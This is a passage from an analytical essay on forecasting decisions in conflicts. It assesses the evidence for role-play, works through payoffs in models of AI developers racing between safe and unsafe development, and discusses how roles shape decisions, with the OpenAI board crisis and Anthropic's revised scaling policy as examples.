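With so few cases, the averages are also imprecise. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts, which would happen only about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. When Armstrong dropped each of the five conflicts in the first study in turn, the role-players' average stayed between 56 and 69 per cent and the game theorists' between 22 and 33. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Even if the eight conflicts were a random sample, a 95 per cent interval for simulated interaction's average accuracy would run from about 45 to 79 per cent. For the modal forecast, the Wilson formula from the previous section gives 53 to 98 per cent.

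The studies also come from very few people. In 2005 Green could identify no research, apart from his own and Armstrong's, that compared the accuracy of reasonable ways of forecasting decisions in conflicts. He and Armstrong then did the role-thinking study together. Armstrong also discloses that he expected reviewers to reject the 2002 paper because it challenged existing beliefs and had surprising results. With the editor's permission, he told Green that the journal would accept it as long as Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. None of this makes the data wrong, but the reviewers had less power than usual to stop the paper, and Armstrong had supplied part of its data. A replication by people with no stake in the method would add more than another study by either of them.

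Other researchers have produced indirect evidence. Armstrong found seven studies in which people acted out the part of a subject in a well-known psychology experiment, and in six of them the results resembled the original. Mixon, for example, had 30 people act out Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which a researcher orders the subject to give someone electric shocks. Eighty per cent of Mixon's players obeyed to the end, compared with 65 per cent of Milgram's real subjects. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the figure, and they said 1 per cent. This strongly supports the claim that acting something out can reveal behaviour that people fail to foresee. It is weaker evidence that role-play can predict whether rival organisations will settle a dispute, because Milgram's subjects were not bargaining with anyone.

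### A forecast made in advance

The best answer to worries about hindsight is to forecast a conflict before its outcome is known, as Armstrong did with the football dispute, which Green calls the 55% Pay Plan. Armstrong says he based the description on reports published on 1 February 1982, before negotiations had begun. The players went on strike in 60 per cent of his ten role-plays, but only 27 per cent of the people who gave an opinion expected a strike. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed his prediction on 8 July, and the real players went on strike later that year.

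This was a genuine forecast, but the published accounts of it don't quite match. Armstrong says the players had three options. Green lists four (a long strike, a medium one, a short one and none) and counts only the long strike as correct. He also gives the role-players a score of 60 per cent. If 60 per cent of the sessions ended in a long strike, the role-plays did very well, because they predicted both the strike and its length. If 60 per cent ended in a strike of any length, the result is much less impressive, because Green reports in the earlier study that 88 per cent of the game theorists predicted some kind of strike, although they disagreed about how long it would last.

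Either way, this is a single conflict, and someone who flipped a coin to guess whether there would be a strike would have had an even chance of being right.

### Few parties, conflict and large change

Armstrong expects role-play to have the biggest advantage when a few parties interact, preferably two, when they are in conflict, and when they face a change too large for experts' experience to cover. He says it is especially useful when there is little information about similar past events.

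Most of this is reasoning that Green's eight conflicts can't confirm, because nearly all of them had two sides and a real dispute, and he didn't compare them with conflicts that lacked these features. The Zenith Investment case raises a small doubt about the first condition. Each session had ten people playing managers with competing interests, and 59 per cent of the sessions reached the real decision. But the ten managers were members of one committee choosing between three options, which is far simpler than ten organisations acting separately.

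Armstrong's evidence about larger numbers comes from Washington and Lee University in Virginia, where students have held mock political conventions since 1908. They play the delegates of the party that is out of office and choose its candidate for president. During the period Armstrong looked at, they usually did this two or three months before the real convention, so their choices were true forecasts. Up to 1984, they named the right candidate 13 times out of 18.

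But the mock convention, a large and elaborate role-play, was no more accurate than opinion polls. From 1936, when polls became available, it was right 8 times out of 12, and the candidate leading the polls at about the same time won the nomination equally often. The two forecasts may not have been independent, since the students could read the polls too, and 12 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference. The comparison also doesn't show how well role-play does when no poll exists. Still, this is the longest series of advance forecasts that Armstrong reports.

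An AI race involves large changes and has few close precedents. It also involves conflict, but developers and governments share an interest in avoiding a disaster, so some of their decisions resemble a problem of trust more than a pay dispute. Armstrong's preference for a few parties is the hardest condition to meet. Negotiations between two governments over a limit on AI development, or a dispute between one regulator and one developer, might come close to meeting it. A decision to release a model usually doesn't, because several rivals, a regulator and large customers may all affect it.

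Of the conflicts Green studied, the two most like an AI race gave very different results. Role-players were right 90 per cent of the time about two states on the edge of war, but only 40 per cent of the time about a takeover in which the companies also had to win over outside shareholders. Two conflicts are weak evidence, especially as the other forecasters also found the first much easier to predict.

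A forecaster could try to meet the condition by having people play only Alder and Birch and covering everyone else in the written description. But she would then have to decide herself what the other developers and the regulator would do, which may be as hard to predict as Alder's actions.

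## Payoffs: what a race game assumes and how people play it

Before a forecaster can have people play Alder and Birch, she has to decide what each company wants, which in a formal game means setting payoffs. Green's game theorists had to guess the payoffs from a short description, which may partly explain their poor results. In a laboratory race, the researchers set the payoffs and tell the players what they are, so wrong guesses about payoffs can't explain a failed prediction.

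### The rules of a two-company race

The race between safe and unsafe development in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, mentioned in the first section, is of this kind. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed it, and *Humans Are More Diverse* reuses it to study language models, which a later section covers. The two companies make their choices at the same moment. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe round by 1.5. Each round also pays a small amount:

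| Your choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from a simple model of a market. Customers spend 4 each round, the companies split it in proportion to their speed, and developing safely costs a company 1. A company therefore earns more in a round by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does.

When the race ends, the company that has gone further wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. Neither knows when the end will come. From the fifth round onwards there is a one in five chance after each round that the race stops, which makes nine rounds on average. (The instructions said ten. Domingos and Han found this slip only when they analysed the data.)

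At the end of the game, a winner that played unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. If M is the maximum risk and the winner played unsafe in k of T rounds, the chance of a setback is M × k/T. With a maximum risk of 0.6, a winner that played unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. If two companies tie, both face the risk. A company that finishes behind faces none, however often it played unsafe.

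### Nine rounds at three levels of risk

Suppose the race lasts exactly nine rounds and the maximum risk is 0.6. Two companies that always play safe each earn 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. A company that always plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 21.6 from the rounds and 100 for winning, but has a 40 per cent chance of keeping that total, so it expects 48.6. The safe rival gets 5.4. If both always play unsafe, each expects 40 per cent of 68, or 27.2.

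Against a safe company, playing unsafe just once has an expected payoff of 103, compared with 59 for playing safe and 48.6 for racing throughout. A company that plays unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, earning 110.4 if it avoids a setback, and the risk of a setback is only 6.7 per cent.

The next table gives your expected payoff at the three levels of maximum risk that the experiment used.

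| Your play | Rival's play | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Safe once | Always unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 0.1 there is hardly a dilemma, because two reckless companies expect 61.2 each, slightly more than two careful ones. Mutual safety becomes the better joint outcome only when the maximum risk passes about 0.13. At 0.6 both companies would prefer mutual safety, but a company facing a reckless rival still does best by matching it. At 0.9 the best reply to a reckless rival is to play safe once, finish half a step behind, and let the rival win the prize and bear the risk. The best reply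 therefore depends on the maximum risk, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

If a company's rival will stay safe whatever happens, the company does better at every level of risk by being unsafe once than by always playing safe. Analysts can miss this if they consider too few strategies. Mutual safety is stable at any maximum risk above about 0.51 if companies can only be always safe or always unsafe, but it is never stable once Domingos and Han add a strategy that starts with an unsafe round and then copies its rival.

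Most of the gain from playing unsafe to get ahead disappears if the rival then does the same. Suppose the rival starts safe and then repeats whatever you did in the previous round. If you play unsafe in the first round and safe afterwards, the rival copies your unsafe move in the second round and catches up, and the race ends in a tie. At a maximum risk of 0.6, your expected payoff is 56, less than the 59 you would have expected from staying safe. Playing unsafe becomes tempting again from the fifth round, when there is a one in five chance that the race will end before the rival can respond.

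### What people did

To predict play in this game, Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that in the main version of the model, players chose the unsafe option 99 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 0.1, 98 per cent at 0.6 and 2 per cent at 0.9.

The human players did not behave this way. Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 0.1, 56 per cent at 0.6 and 56 per cent at 0.9. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 0.9 than at 0.6, but they found no clear difference. They had also expected each person's appetite for gambling, measured in a separate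 test, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

Here the simulation failed to predict what people would do, even though the payoffs were known exactly. The model fits better if copying depends less on earnings and players change strategy at random more often, but Domingos and Han chose those settings after seeing the data. The prediction may have been poor partly because people respond differently to the same payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* sorts the players into types and finds that about 39 per cent began cautiously, while 50 per cent began aggressively and then tended to respond to their rival. The types are not sharply separated, so these percentages are only a guide.

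The small drop between 0.1 and the higher levels is hard to interpret. Domingos and Han added the 0.1 version later, after the first results surprised them, and recruited different people for it. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players at 0.1, 23 per cent at 0.6 and 43 per cent at 0.9. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

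The results didn't support their main prediction, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals, with the odds of choosing unsafe more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe round as after a safe one. Players who had started with an unsafe round were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later, though this link weakened when the analysis included what had happened in between.

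The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, has less support. In the fullest analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe when both companies had just played safe, but this result was barely statistically significant. It was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. After players had just played unsafe themselves, being further behind was estimated to make them less likely to choose unsafe again.

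The researchers found all of these links by searching the data, so the links are exploratory and still need to be tested on new players. Even the response to rivals shrank by more than half, and became uncertain, in the kind of analysis they had originally registered, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play. No group played without a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. The result helps show how quickly one careless move can lead to another, but the prize was only £2, and it would be a stretch to use the 56 per cent as a forecast for companies with billions at stake.

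### What second place is worth

In this game the loser gets nothing, but the prize could instead be split, with 60 for the winner and 40 for the loser. At a maximum risk of 0.6, matching a company that always plays unsafe would still bring 27.2, but always playing safe against it would bring 45.4, and playing safe just once would bring 56.6, so no company would have a reason to match a reckless rival. A company could still gain by getting slightly ahead of a safe one, but it would expect 65.7, compared with 103 when the winner takes everything, and that is not much more than the 59 it gets from a tie. A forecaster who assumes that the winner takes everything is therefore already much closer to predicting a race.

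*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes the value of second place in its model. (Stuart Armstrong is not the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.) Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a limit μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

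A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI has to work and the team has to care who built it. Against this, the team wins 1 time in n anyway, and on those occasions the cut adds to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

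s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s.

The following figures come from the model's formulas with two teams and μ = 1. At that value, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in ability by dropping all precautions.

| What the teams know | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
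| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

With five teams, enmity of 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 80 per cent. These figures are useful for the direction of the effects, but they are not estimates of real danger, since nobody has measured μ or e for an actual company. Halving the enmity makes a large difference in the first and last rows.

Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety, and so does a leader that can see a close rival behind it. Armstrong and colleagues assume, however, that every team chooses its safety level once and then finds out who won. This means a team can't see a rival cutting corners and respond, though players in the laboratory race seem to have done this.

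### What a regulator could change

The laboratory race derives from a model in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). *To regulate or not* used the model to study when regulation helps. Its companies also choose between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe ones move s times as fast (here s means speed, not safety). The first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize. In every round there is also some chance that a regulator, or anyone else, exposes an unsafe company, which then earns nothing that round.

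When the prize is close and very large, the income from each round hardly matters. Two unsafe companies share the same prize as two safe ones and reach it s times as fast, but they keep it only if no setback occurs. If p is the risk of a setback, their average earnings per round are s(1 − p) times those of safe companies. Safety is better for the pair when p is greater than 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent if unsafe development is one and a half times as fast.

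Companies in the model copy whoever does best, and an unsafe company that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the model predicts that companies will play unsafe even though all of them would be better off playing safe. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed in this range but would do harm below it by slowing useful work. Above it, companies play safe without regulation. With five companies instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to contain one that plays unsafe and wins.

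The advice against regulating at low risk depends on a narrow measure of social welfare. Han and colleagues use the average payoff of the companies in the race, which leaves out people who might be hurt by an unsafe product. A 30 per cent risk of a serious setback can therefore count as acceptable if the prize arrives soon enough. Including the public could greatly widen the range of conditions in which regulation is justified.

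The model is more helpful on what kind of regulation might change a decision. In a short race for a huge prize, exposure makes almost no difference, even if the company loses its income for several rounds, because that income is tiny compared with the prize. In a long race, most of what a company earns is its income from each round, so the chance of exposure becomes one of the main influences on its choice. Someone forecasting how Alder will respond to a new fine should therefore compare the fine with what Alder thinks it would gain by being first, not with Alder's current revenue. The model doesn't cover a regulator that could take away the prize by blocking the release altogether.

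### If the harm falls on everyone

In Domingos and Han's model, a setback hurts only the company that wins. That reasonably describes a product recall or a ruined reputation, but not a disaster that also harms rivals and the public. *Racing to the Precipice* instead gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, means that the disaster affects them all equally.

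One might expect shared harm to make companies more careful, but it needn't. Suppose that the winner's setback in the laboratory race also wiped out the loser's earnings. A company that edged ahead of a safe rival at a maximum risk of 0.9 would still expect 99.4, because the harm to the rival costs it nothing. What changes is the position of the careful company. Letting a reckless rival win used to bring a certain 16.6. Now that money survives only one time in ten, so it is worth 1.7, and matching the rival is worth 6.8 if the tied companies face a single common accident. Racing has become the better reply. (If each of the tied companies could separately cause an accident that ruined both, matching would be worth only 0.7 and holding back would win again.)

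Han and colleagues found something similar when they spread the loss in their own model. In a short race, spreading the loss made little difference, since a safe company that loses to an unsafe one has little left to lose. In a long race, it made unsafe play more common, because caution no longer protected a company from other companies' accidents. They conclude that holding unsafe companies responsible for bad outcomes should limit unsafe behaviour, at least in long races. Legal liability shifts some of the shared harm back onto the company that caused it.

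The risk of shared harm can restrain firms that have time to react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

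Suppose that profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that being ahead of safety research carries the same yearly risk of disaster however large the gap. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year with no risk of disaster. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so it is worse for both firms once the yearly risk passes about 5 per cent.

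That comparison shows what would be best for the pair but doesn't predict what the firms will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and lasting restraint, only racing is an equilibrium at low risk and only restraint is at high risk. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as it did when Alder and Birch both feared an accident. Watching people interact might add most in this situation, although nobody has tested whether role-players settle on the same expectations as real managers.

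*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much bleaker. It argues that the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. The two models disagree largely because they assume different things about what waiting achieves. If Birch will go ahead whatever Alder does, Alder faces the catastrophe either way, so its size doesn't affect Alder's decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses can restart later and its rival also has profits to protect, so holding back may lead the rival to hold back too.

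The two models also help explain why researchers disagree about secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm could build a lead before its rival noticed. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams are safest when they know least. Seeing a rival's progress helps a company that can respond to it, but can hurt if the company learns only how close the competition is. A forecaster choosing between the models would want to know how quickly Alder finds out what Birch is doing and whether it could change its plans in time.

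### If the companies disagree about the risk

Everyone in the laboratory race saw the same maximum risk on the screen, but real developers have to estimate it and may disagree widely.

Suppose Alder believes the maximum risk is 0.1 and Birch believes it is 0.9. Alder sees little reason ever to play safe. Birch expects Alder to race and, by its own risk estimate, does best to play safe once and finish just behind. Alder then wins, with a payoff that it expects to be about 107. If the true maximum is 0.6, Alder's expected payoff is actually about 47, less than the 59 that both would have earned by staying safe. The company with the lower risk estimate sets the pace, and Birch's greater caution does not reduce Alder's risk. If the harm is shared, Birch also suffers from Alder's mistake.

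Disagreement about the risk can also prevent a deal that would suit both sides. In the example with a threshold of 5 per cent a year, a company that puts the risk at 2 per cent thinks it would lose by slowing down, even if its rival puts the risk at 10 per cent and promises to slow down too. To forecast a pause, a forecaster therefore needs each company's own estimate of the risk of an AI disaster, especially the least worried company's.

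### Goals in a role description

A role-play has no table of payoffs, so players judge what they stand to gain or lose largely from the written description. The laboratory race gave players numerical payoffs, but its instructions also asked them to act for a company competing for technological supremacy and called the two choices SAFE and UNSAFE. Some players may have wanted supremacy for its own sake, and others may have disliked pressing a button labelled "unsafe". No group played the same game with neutral labels, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the wording mattered. However, some language models did choose differently when the story changed and the rules stayed the same.

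The effect could be stronger in a role-play, where the players have little other information. The description of Alder's managers could say "You must not let Birch reach customers first" or "You would sooner come second than release a product that might ruin the company." The first sentence gives Alder high enmity, as *Racing to the Precipice* uses the term, and the second gives it low enmity. Both might be true of the same company. If the writer includes only the first, most sessions may end in an early release, and the result will look like a discovery about race dynamics even though the writer's choice of sentence produced it.

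If the game leaves the goals out, players will bring their own idea of what a technology company wants. It is better to take the goals from evidence about the real company, such as what it gave up in the past when speed and caution conflicted. The forecaster can then change one goal in some sessions and keep everything else the same.

A formal game can help her choose which goal to change. In the laboratory race, arithmetic alone showed that the best reply to a reckless rival depends heavily on the risk, the value of second place and who suffers from an accident. If the description of Alder is vague about any of these, the players will have to make their own assumptions, which may differ between groups. Unlike the arithmetic, the role-play can then show how people who want several things at once choose between them when a rival is pressing them for an answer.

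## Roles: who plays, and whether real actors keep to their parts

A role description can state Alder's goals accurately and still lead to a bad forecast. Anyone who uses one assumes that Alder's managers decide as they do mainly because of their position, so that strangers in the same position would decide much the same way. If the managers' personalities matter more, the players are poor stand-ins for them. The forecast may also be wrong if the goals of the position change before the real decision, because the players will have pursued the old ones.

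### How far a position shapes decisions

A job title can change someone's judgement. In *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*, Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961) gave people the same figures and asked them for estimates. Those with the title "cost analyst" made substantially different estimates from those with the title "market analyst". The researchers hypothesised that people in such jobs assume a mistake in one direction will hurt them more than a mistake in the other. A cost analyst, for example, might expect more blame for guessing too low. Statman and Tyebjee later repeated the study with similar results, according to Armstrong. But the participants were making estimates rather than decisions, and they had no opponent.

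Participants did face opponents in the experiment by Babcock and colleagues on the order of reading, mentioned earlier. The experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), used a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both players in a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony, guessed what the judge had awarded, and had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and others only just before they negotiated. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

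Everyone in this experiment negotiated in a role, so the difference came from whether they already had that role when they read the evidence. If the same thing happens at Alder, its managers will find a worrying safety report less convincing than an outsider would, and people playing the managers may show the same bias without anyone telling them to.

The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, apparently because they gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side. But the difference was much smaller, and one of the statistical tests favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner count the replication as a success, which seems too favourable a reading of these results.

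### The Panalba experiment

For *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), Armstrong had groups of seven people play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company. The players were management students and people on executive training courses, not real directors. They read that Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba was causing an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and that competitors sold equally good substitutes without the serious side effects at about the same price. A panel of impartial scientists had unanimously recommended a ban, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to impose one. Each group had 45 minutes to choose one of five options, from recalling the drug immediately to fighting the ban by legal and political means.

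None of the 57 groups in the standard version recalled the drug, and 79 per cent chose to fight the ban, as Upjohn had done. By 1988 Armstrong had run 83 such groups in 12 countries. None had recalled the drug, and 76 per cent had chosen to fight. But when he described the case to 71 people without giving them roles, 97 per cent called Upjohn's decision irresponsible, and only 2 per cent said they would have made it if they had been chairman.

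The players' backgrounds seemed to matter little. Swedish groups chose to fight 72 per cent of the time and American groups 79 per cent. Groups of older managers chose to fight 73 per cent of the time and groups of younger managers 81 per cent. But there were only 18 Swedish groups and 15 older ones, so Armstrong could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The contrast between 2 and 79 per cent exaggerates the effect of the role, because the people without roles answered alone and already knew what Upjohn had done. Armstrong also describes a study by Brief and colleagues, who asked 44 people to imagine being a board member and to send in a vote for a meeting they could not attend. Thirty-nine per cent voted to withdraw the drug, but none of the groups that met and played the board withdrew it. Meeting as a group therefore probably accounts for part of the apparent effect of the role.

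The role descriptions may also have pushed players towards fighting the FDA. In the president's description, a lawyer had suggested asking a judge he knew personally to block the FDA, and another director's description included a suggestion to appeal to doctors. No description included a suggestion of a recall or an argument on the patients' behalf. Armstrong based the roles on Upjohn's annual report and a journalist's account, but he had to improvise where these lacked information.

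The role-play may have predicted Upjohn's decision correctly for partly the wrong reason. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) printed the company's reply, which was that the FDA had been wrong, that some thirty countries allowed the drug, and that Upjohn would fight again. If the real directors believed this, they thought they were defending a useful medicine, while the players had read that it was needlessly killing people. Role-play might therefore fail in a case where the directors' beliefs mattered more. So a forecaster simulating Alder should describe the risks as Alder's managers see them, even if she thinks the managers are mistaken.

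### Changing what the position requires

Armstrong also ran versions that changed the directors' duties. In one, the role descriptions said the board had resolved in 1950 to represent the shareholders and maximise profits. In another, they said it had resolved to consider everyone who contributed to the firm, including customers and employees. In a third, four of the seven seats went to representatives of employees, customers, suppliers and the local community. Players in the last two versions also saw estimates of the losses each option would cause for shareholders, customers and employees, while players in the shareholder version saw only the shareholders' losses.

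| Version | Groups | Fight the ban | Middle options | Recall the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard roles | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Board serves shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Board serves all groups | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Groups have their own seats | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Giving players a different duty, together with information about the harm, cut the share choosing to fight by more than two-thirds. When Armstrong gave only the information to groups with the standard roles, they chose to fight slightly more often, if anything. Telling players that a board serves its shareholders changed almost nothing, so they had apparently assumed it from the start. Yet of 268 people he asked before they played, 76 per cent said that as managers they would consider all affected groups. After playing, they rated their own behaviour as closer to serving shareholders.

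These results are good evidence that a person's position affects their decisions. They also show that the forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster describes that position. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that Alder's board served only its shareholders could get nearly the opposite forecast from the same players.

There is less evidence that position matters more than personality. Armstrong's best example comes from Crow and Noel, who disguised the events that led to the American annexation of Texas and asked people to decide as Mexico's leader, on a scale from 1 (peaceful) to 11 (warlike). Historians thought 1 or 2 would have been best, but only 1 per cent of players chose either. The players knew the leader's position but not his reputation, and 57 per cent chose 4 or 5, which is about where his real decision fell.

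That is one leader, however, and researchers usually assign roles at random so that personality won't affect the comparison. Companies don't choose chief executives at random. A founder may have the job because he takes risks most people would refuse, and a student playing him probably won't take them.

### Experts, students and leaders

If position matters most, a forecaster can save money by recruiting students. Armstrong found little evidence against doing so. He cites a 1977 review by Mandel, in which political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices, and a 1980 study that found considerable similarities in how students and non-students make decisions. He advises recruiting people similar to the real parties if that is cheap, and otherwise people who are somewhat similar.

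Green tried matching players to their parts in the Zenith Investment case. For eight sessions he asked for "natural leaders" to play the chairman and for students good at quantitative analysis to play the finance director or chief planner. Five of the eight sessions reached the real decision, as did five of the nine with random casting. The matching was loose, though, since even a student who is a natural leader differs greatly from the chairman of a steel company.

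Green's only real test of experience was in the Nurses Dispute, where two of the 22 groups consisted of union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Both groups' answers were correct but, as mentioned earlier, were guesses about how play would have ended. Two groups are also far too few to show whether experience matters. Both would be right 64 per cent of the time if experienced groups matched the other groups' 80 per cent accuracy, and 25 per cent of the time if experienced groups were right only half the time.

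It may matter more that neither group had reached an agreement, while most of the others finished within an hour. Experienced people may bargain harder. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck et al., 2014), 102 senior people from policy and business played a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. They rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, and those with more experience demanded more. Students playing two governments might therefore agree to a limit on AI development that real diplomats would turn down.

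In a decision experiment closer to a wargame, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave military officers and students the same counterterrorism problem (*Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World in Political Science, Military Affairs, and International Relations?*). More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while over 90 per cent of the officers wanted to act. A forecast based on the students would have given far too much weight to inaction.

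*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) is more reassuring. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups decide. He mostly compared how the groups responded when one feature of a situation changed. Two groups can respond alike to a change even if one of them is more aggressive throughout. Students may therefore be good enough to show whether a rival's launch makes Alder more likely to release, but less reliable for estimating how likely a release is.

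None of these three studies had teams act out a whole conflict, so they don't show how much casting affects a role-play forecast. The forecaster could test this by running a few extra sessions with people who have made similar decisions. Former managers of AI companies would be the obvious choice for Alder, though they may bring old loyalties and knowledge of real disputes that isn't in the description. If they decide differently from the students, she would need to find out whether they know something the students don't or just bargain differently.

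### OpenAI's board crisis

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 show what can go wrong when one player represents a whole developer. At the time, a non-profit's board controlled the company, and the board's duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had reportedly committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as board chair, and he resigned that day. Over the weekend investors and staff pressed for Altman's return, but the board hired a second interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research team.

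More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although as a director he had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier. By 22 November OpenAI had announced a deal to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

In March 2024, OpenAI summarised a law firm's review and attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Many people saw the dismissal instead as a fight between safety and commercial speed.

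A role-play with one player for OpenAI and one for Microsoft could not have produced these events. Adding a separate player for the board might have produced Altman's dismissal, since the directors had the power to dismiss him and their role description could have mentioned that they distrusted him. To produce his return as well, the forecaster would have needed to include the staff, who had no vote but nearly all of whom could leave for the same employer. The staff also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

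It is hard to tell whether Sutskever changed sides because of his positions or for personal reasons. He may have acted first as a director and then as a leader of the research staff. Or he may have regretted what was happening to the company and to people he knew, which someone else in the same positions might not have done. A role description that called him only "a board member" would have left out both possibilities.

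### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic changed a commitment under the same chief executive. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this commitment in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

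Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster had based Anthropic's role description on its policy at the time and written, "You will stop training if your safeguards are inadequate." This summary would have been fair then but wrong by March. Most of her sessions might have ended in a pause simply because the players followed their instructions.

It would have been safer to describe the company's goals and present the commitment as something it had promised. Anthropic had long argued that developers concerned about safety should be among the leaders in AI. Players who knew this and saw a rival pulling ahead might have decided to drop the promise themselves, if that was among their listed options. This is easy to say in hindsight, since in January many people would have taken the written promise as the best available evidence of what Anthropic would do.

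Whether Anthropic's goals changed is debatable. One view is that it always wanted both safety and to be among the leading developers, and decided that pausing while its rivals continued would not improve safety. Another is that it came to care more about keeping up with them. The difference matters to a forecaster because the first view suggests Anthropic would still pause if its rivals did, while the second makes that less certain.

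The risk of a change like this grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 3 per cent chance each month that a developer will change its leader or a goal that matters to the decision. The role description then has a 97 per cent chance of staying accurate through a 30-day forecast like the one about Alder's release, a 69 per cent chance over a year, and a 48 per cent chance over two years.

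### Who "the developer" and "the government" are

Who matters inside a developer depends on the decision. A routine launch may involve only the chief executive and a few managers, while a long pause could bring in everyone in this table.

| Position | What its holder may want | How it can affect a release or a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Board | To carry out its legal duty, whether to a mission or to shareholders | Replace the chief executive |
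| Chief executive | To keep the company ahead and keep the job | Set the launch date and the conditions |
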